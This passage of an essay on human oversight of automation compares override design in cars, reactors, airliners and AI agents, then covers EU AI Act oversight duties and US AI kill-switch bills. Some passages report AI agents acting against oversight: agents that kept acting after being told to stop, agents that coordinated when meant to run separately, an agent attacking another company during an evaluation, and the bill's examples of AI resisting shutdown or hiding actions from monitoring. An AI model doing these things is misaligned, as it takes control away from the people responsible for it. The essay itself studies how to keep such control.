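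Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action beforehand to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the change resembles the move from manual to supervisory control in other industries. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many users evidently interrupt to redirect the agent, so a stop button that discarded its work would serve them badly.

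Being able to see an agent's work helps only if the user is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who stepped away briefly would miss a typical one. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026, exceeding Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective monitoring. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Those stops are useful because they do not require constant attention, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may show none.

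Other products leave less room for intervention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and placed chat agents at levels 1 to 3 on its autonomy scale, with users able to respond between turns. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, work at levels 4 and 5, and the index found that users had limited means of intervening while these agents were running. Companies often supervise business agents closely during setup, but the agents then run in response to events without anyone involved, so an operator may not know that there is an agent to interrupt.

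The AI Agent Index is useful for comparing what products offer, but it does not show how well their controls work. Its researchers read documentation and tried some interfaces but, as the index states, did not run experimental tests. Khan's results show why testing matters, because the frameworks in that study also had documented controls.

### Are the failures typical?

People who use agents every day may object that these cases are a misleading sample, because nobody writes an article about an agent that stopped when its user pressed a key. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions for its study, and if a large share of them had failed, users would surely have complained loudly. Most mistakes also do little harm, and an agent that stops ten seconds late has usually done nothing its user can't undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared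 to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

This is a good objection to any claim that agents are generally out of control. The incidents with the inbox, the training run and the wiki, like the accidents in the air and at sea, show how control can fail but not how often. The objection is weaker against the claim that builders should test their controls. Khan examined widely used software rather than incidents, and found faults in every framework. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of the actions is about 8,000. Some were as minor as an email to a customer, but a low average does not help an operator whose agent is about to take a serious one.

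Anthropic's figures also count how often people interrupted an agent, but don't cover what happened afterwards. To measure control, a company would need to record when the operator gave the stop command, when the agent took its last action, and what it did in between. It could then report, for example, that 99% of runs ended within two seconds of the command and that the remaining 1% carried out an average of 12 further actions. Figures like these would show whether the objection holds.

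Homeland Security News Wire proposes that organisations run what it calls a stand-down drill before anything goes wrong. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to its systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends running the drill with teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and an operator who ended one of those processes would still have had to stop the rest.

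## When operators should be able to override

Operators who can override automation might do so when it is right as well as when it is wrong. Designers therefore sometimes withhold an override, even from operators who can see exactly what the automation is doing. This is a decision about authority, or whose command prevails when operator and automation disagree. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, describe three common ways of dividing work between people and machines: automating whatever is possible, giving each task to whichever does it better, and aiming for the best economic result. Any of them can leave the human without the final say, which the textbook calls the authority problem.

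### Automation that operators may watch but not countermand

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. When the two differ, it brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line. On most cars a dashboard lamp flashes while this happens, but the driver can't realistically cancel it during a skid. Few drivers would do better without it, since they can't brake individual wheels themselves. In its 2007 rule requiring the system on new cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that it prevents 34% of single-vehicle crashes among passenger cars and 59% among sport utility vehicles. The rule lets manufacturers fit an "off" button, which helps a driver pull away in deep snow, but the system must turn back on the next time the car starts.

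Nuclear plants restrict operators more formally. An interlock may keep a valve shut while the pressure behind it is too high, and a protection system shuts the reactor down when readings cross set limits. Under IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US regulations adopt, a protective action must finish once it starts. Only a deliberate step by the operator may then return the system to normal.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a standard warning against letting operators intervene too freely. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but within minutes the operators cut back the flow, because a high reading on a level gauge suggested that the system held too much water. About half the core melted. The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been a fairly insignificant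 incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

But the operators also had a bad display. The light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent a command to close it, not whether it had closed. Had they known the valve was open, they might well have left the pumps running, so the accident supports better displays as much as it supports locking the pumps on. Locking them on also has a drawback, because pumps sometimes start when nothing is wrong and somebody has to stop them. German nuclear practice avoids part of this dilemma by requiring automatic systems to manage the first 30 minutes of the accidents a plant is designed for, which gives operators time to think before they are needed.

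### Hard and soft limits in the air

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots can override the flight computers' limits. On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the A320 in 1988, the computers normally block any command that would stall the aircraft, bank it beyond 67 degrees or load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. Pilots call these hard limits. Boeing gave the 777, which entered service in 1995, soft limits. If a pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can still bank more steeply by turning it harder.

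Hard limits are useful when a pilot is startled. A crew that suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the sidestick all the way back and get close to the aircraft's best climb, without having to judge how near it is to a stall. In an emergency that no designer foresaw, soft limits are better because the pilot can exceed them, and may prefer to damage the aircraft and survive.

US Airways flight 1549, the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese disabled its engines, is good evidence for the Airbus approach. The NTSB found that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. The software also reduced the effect of his final pulls, so the nose stayed a little lower than he commanded.

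Hard limits do worst when the computers have false data, as they did on Lufthansa 1829. On Qantas flight 72, off Western Australia in 2008, a faulty unit sent false angle-of-attack readings to an Airbus A330's computers, which twice pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first this had no effect, and more than 100 people were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported that this flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

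Hard limits can also disappear when sensors fail. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the A330's computers stopped protecting it against a stall. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

The best-known case for letting pilots exceed a limit is the China Airlines 747 that Norman described. Its crew pulled out of their dive at more than 5 g, twice what an Airbus would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. Whether they needed to pull that hard is unclear, since they levelled off with about 9,500 feet to spare. The opposite case is a Colgan Air turboprop that crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. As it slowed towards a stall, the captain pulled the column back instead of lowering the nose, and he kept pulling when a device called a stick pusher pushed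 the column forward.

These accidents cannot show which approach is safer overall, because airliners of both makes crash very rarely and differ in age, routes and crew training as well as in whether the pilot can override the computers. The accidents do suggest that hard limits fail when sensors give the computers wrong data, and that soft limits fail when the pilot is mistaken. Airbus's hard limits are not absolute, because a crew can remove them by switching off some of the units that supply data to the computers, as the Lufthansa crew eventually did.

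### What an override costs

The earlier calculation of an operator's chances included only errors that the operator should correct. To decide whether an override is worth having, a designer must also count the times the operator interferes with automation that is working properly.

Suppose the automation acts wrongly on a share q of occasions. When it is wrong, the operator overrides it successfully with probability h, and each success prevents harm W. When it is right, the operator overrides it by mistake with probability f, and each mistake causes harm R. The override does more good than harm if

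q × h × W > (1 − q) × f × R

Whether an override prevents more accidents than it causes depends on how often the automation is wrong. In a hypothetical example, the operator catches 90% of the automation's errors and wrongly overrides it 1% of the times it is right. Each correct override prevents one accident, and each wrong one causes one. If the automation is wrong once in 10,000 activations, the override prevents an average of 0.9 accidents over those activations and causes about 100. If it is wrong once in 20, the override prevents 450 accidents over the same number of activations and causes 95. The two effects balance when the automation is wrong about once in 91 activations.

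The arguments for and against overriding therefore depend on how reliable the automation is (q), but also on time, reversibility and knowledge. An operator with half a second to act will rarely catch an error, so h is low, and a panicked reaction may raise f. If people can undo the automation's mistakes afterwards, W is small and an instant override matters less. If they can undo a mistaken override, R is small and there is little reason to forbid overrides. An operator who knows something the automation does not, such as what a customer said on the phone that morning, has a higher h and a lower f.

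| Automation | How reliable it is | Time for a person to decide | Whether people can undo a wrong action | What the operator may know that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | Very | Under a second | No | That the car is stuck in snow |
| Reactor shutdown | Very | Often seconds | Yes, at the cost of lost output | Usually little |
| Stall protection | Very, unless the sensors are wrong | Seconds near the ground, longer at altitude | Often, with enough height | That speed and attitude look normal |
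| AI agent deleting email | Varies with the task | As long as the harness waits | Only if copies remain | What the user meant |

The case for withholding an override is good for stability control and reactor shutdown, but poor for the email agent. Stall protection falls in between, which may be why two competent manufacturers disagree about it.

Designers rarely know these numbers. Skraaning and colleagues write that Boeing expected MCAS never to need human intervention, but the US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX found that Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise a wrong activation within seconds and counter it. That value of h was optimistic for pilots who had never heard of MCAS. A designer who withholds an override is relying on an estimate of how often the automation will be wrong, and has most reason to doubt that estimate when the automation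 gets all its information from one sensor.

### Shneiderman, Maes and delegation

The question of whether the user or the software should have authority also arises in ordinary office software. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) presents a conference debate in which Pattie Maes of MIT argued for software agents that act on a user's behalf, while Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for interfaces that users control directly.

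Maes started from the limits of human attention. In a direct manipulation interface, nothing happens until the user gives a command, so the computer is little help with complex tasks or with searches that may run indefinitely. She argued that as software and data multiplied, untrained people would have to delegate. They would no longer control, or be responsible for, every move the computer makes, and would share the work of monitoring events and carrying out tasks with agents. She compared the result to giving almost everyone the support staff that only a privileged few had.

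Shneiderman thought most users wanted comprehensible, predictable and controllable interfaces. He doubted that software could easily work out what people intended, or that vague statements of a goal were usually enough. He makes the fuller argument in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. Direct manipulation keeps the relevant objects on the screen and lets users act on them in small, fast, reversible steps. If an adaptive system occasionally surprises users, they have to stop and find out what happened, and they may not be able to undo the change. Asking them before each change would help but would also interrupt their work.

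He used "comprehensible" to mean that an interface shows users what they can act on and what effects their actions have. This differs from apparency, because he wanted the workings hidden. His example is a car's ignition, where turning a key sets off complex calculations that the driver never sees. An interface could meet his standard while showing almost none of what the SAT model calls reasoning. An agent that explained itself at length would fail to meet it if users couldn't undo its actions.

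Maes and Shneiderman both used the video recorder as evidence. Maes pointed to recorders blinking 12:00 as proof that people could not manage their devices unaided. Shneiderman cited owners who did not trust themselves to program a recording as proof that people avoid complex behaviour they cannot predict. The example supports either conclusion, since a better agent or a better control panel could have fixed the problem.

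Maes's argument depends on agents guessing correctly most of the time or making mistakes that do little harm, while Shneiderman's depends on users having time to direct each step and being able to reverse their actions. Nobody can unsend an email once the recipient has read it, so the user needs control before it is sent. Claude Code users approve almost every prompt, which supports Maes's point about attention. But they are more willing to reject whole plans, which suggests that people can delegate and still keep the kind of control Shneiderman describes if they exercise it over larger decisions.

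Hornbæk and colleagues write that both speakers agreed later in the debate that users should be able to manipulate agents directly. That agreement led to "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step.

### A rule for when to act and when to ask

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out the best-known version of this middle position in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Several of his twelve principles concern uncertainty about what the user wants and the consequences of guessing wrong. Another is to give users an efficient way to start and stop the automation directly, so they can override the software even when it initiates the action.

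Horvitz illustrated his principles for mixed-initiative interfaces with LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

The rule behind this compares expected benefits. In a simplified version, a wanted action gains the user B and an unwanted one costs C. With p as the probability that the user wants it, the program should act without asking only if

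p > C / (C + B)

Suppose opening a filled-in calendar form saves 20 seconds when the user wants it and takes 5 seconds to close when the user doesn't. The program should open the form if the probability that the user wants it is above 5/25, or 20%. If the program can also ask a question that takes 2 seconds to answer, it should ask when that probability is between 10% and 60%. Below 10% it should do nothing, and above 60% it should open the form without asking, because asking would take more time on average than closing unwanted forms.

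Suppose deleting a batch of old email saves 5 seconds if the user wants it deleted and takes 495 seconds to undo if not. If the program can't ask first, it should delete the email only when p, the probability that the user wants this, is above 99%. If it can ask, it should do so whenever p is between 40% and about 99.6%. The same program with the same information should therefore leave a person in charge of one action but not another, purely because one is harder to reverse.

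The calculation assumes that the user reads the question and answers it correctly. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a designer who relies on the user's answer will overestimate the value of asking. The rule also needs a good estimate of p, which an agent lacks when it has misunderstood its instructions.

Horseback riding is a less mathematical example of the same compromise. As Hornbæk and colleagues explain, a rider can leave the reins loose when the horse knows the path and tighten them when it doesn't. The proposal is for vehicles to offer both kinds of control, whereas many semi-autonomous cars make the driver choose between steering and not steering.

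### How rules separate seeing from intervening

Regulators have begun to write separate requirements for visibility and control. US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1302, adopted in 2013, covers equipment that airline crews use from their seats. Manufacturers must provide the controls and information the crew need for their tasks, and both must be accessible and usable in a way that fits the urgency of the task. The equipment must also behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design must let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task".

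A manufacturer cannot meet the intervention requirement by improving a display. But the phrase "appropriate to the task" allows for hard limits, because a regulator may decide that the crew should not be able to override the automation in some tasks. A companion rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires that each pilot have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, and that the autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot applies force against it. The second requirement would cover the fault at Nagoya, where the stabiliser moved against the crew's inputs.

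Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, to stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and to interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

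Halting a system does not always leave it in a "safe state". A self-driving shuttle that stops on a railway crossing, for example, puts its passengers in danger. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who may read a system's scores but needs a manager's permission to depart from them would probably not qualify. Neither article sets a standard for how often overseers must catch errors, so a company could provide every required control and still have overseers who approve almost everything.

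The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### The American shutdown bills

Members of the US Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would require some way to stop AI systems. The most detailed, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that offer others AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

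The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime.

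Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would issue orders to developers, without direct access to their servers. Officials might begin by ordering a company to limit computing power or disable one capability. The company would then have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would check by audit, inspection or operational data. These checks are useful because a company may report a pause that has not actually happened.

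The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which leaves a large gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach of Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that its sponsors cite in support of it. Timing probably explains the mismatch. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that an incident no longer counts as testing once the agent attacks another company, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

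Other proposals give different people the power to intervene, or focus on seeing what agents do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers the Senate's AI Emergency Button Act.

| Bill | Who could intervene | Latest reported status |
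|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The company, on its own initiative or on a Homeland Security order | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Senator Rand Paul blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November without publishing new text |
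| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that use agents, following federal guidelines on tracking and controlling them | Sponsors announced it on 9 September; not yet introduced a week later |

Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they will have a hard time, partly because President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

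Paul objected to the Senate bill because he thought an open-ended mandate could cover ordinary tools. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who doubts that the government could use such a law fast enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

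Thierer is probably right about speed. An order under the House bill would come only after an official had consulted two other agencies and determined that an incident had occurred, and the company would have 15 days to report the incident. In an emergency that lasts minutes, the only useful part of the bill would be the standing requirement that the company be able to stop its own system, which would help even if the department never issued an order.

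IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that stopping a model could also do harm by disrupting critical services that depend on it. The House bill would have officials consider this risk, and lists switching to a backup or an earlier version among the possible measures. IT Brew also asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the authority to stop AI inside business software. The bill assigns the duty to vendors that meet its thresholds, but would not give users a button to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files.

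A security specialist in the same article recommends credentials that expire after a set time. The agent then loses access whether or not anybody is watching, which helps when inattention makes approval prompts and stop buttons ineffective. This method suits routine tasks better than emergencies, because an agent can do a lot of damage before its access expires.

### Blame for what people could watch but not change

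Decisions about authority also affect who takes the blame. Shneiderman called clear responsibility for failures a critical issue for designers and complained that advocates of agents usually avoided it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can protect the technology and its makers by absorbing moral and legal responsibility, even when that person had limited control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

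Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. In both, the public focused more on the operators, who had made real mistakes, than on the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island or the sudden loss of protection on the Air France flight. The Kemeny commission was fairer than much of the commentary because it traced the operators' errors at Three Mile Island to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

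In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking during automated driving, and its own system gave the safety driver no early alert. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

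The Uber driver had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, and so could intervene as well as watch. The driver's whole job was to monitor the road, and the NTSB named the failure to do so as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers. Blaming the driver was fair but incomplete, because it left out the people who had made one person's attention the last protection against a fault, in a task that Bainbridge had shown people do badly.

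Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), extends the criticism to rules like Article 14. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used in decisions about benefits or bail. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations do not reliably help. The policies provide false reassurance, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off its decisions.

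Green's argument goes further than Elish's, because many of the overseers he describes have an override and are allowed to use it. An official with 300 cases a day can reject any of the algorithm's recommendations but has no time to find the ones that should be rejected. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before seeking approval from the public or its representatives. Approval prompts would probably have failed this test. The standard is demanding, and some agencies would have to go back to unaided human decisions, which may be no better.

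People who lack an override still have duties. A lifeguard cannot calm the sea, but is responsible for watching it and calling swimmers in. It can be fair to ask someone to monitor a system they cannot control if they can tell when something is wrong, have someone to alert, and can expect that person to act in time. The employer also has to make clear that raising the alarm is the job, and leave them enough time and attention to do it.

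By that standard, investigators could fairly criticise the *McCain*'s bridge team for not warning nearby ships by radio, even though the team believed it had lost steering. The DSEwiki moderator had no comparable duty towards OpenAI's agents because the moderator didn't know whose they were or whom to tell. The duty of the OpenAI employee who acknowledged the September alert depends on whether that person could stop the run or knew how to reach someone who could.

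The librarian's only duty is to warn the contractor. If readers complain about a cold Thursday evening, it is fair to ask the librarian whether anyone telephoned the contractor. Responsibility for the schedule lies with the contractor and with whoever extended the opening hours without telling the person who controlled the heating.
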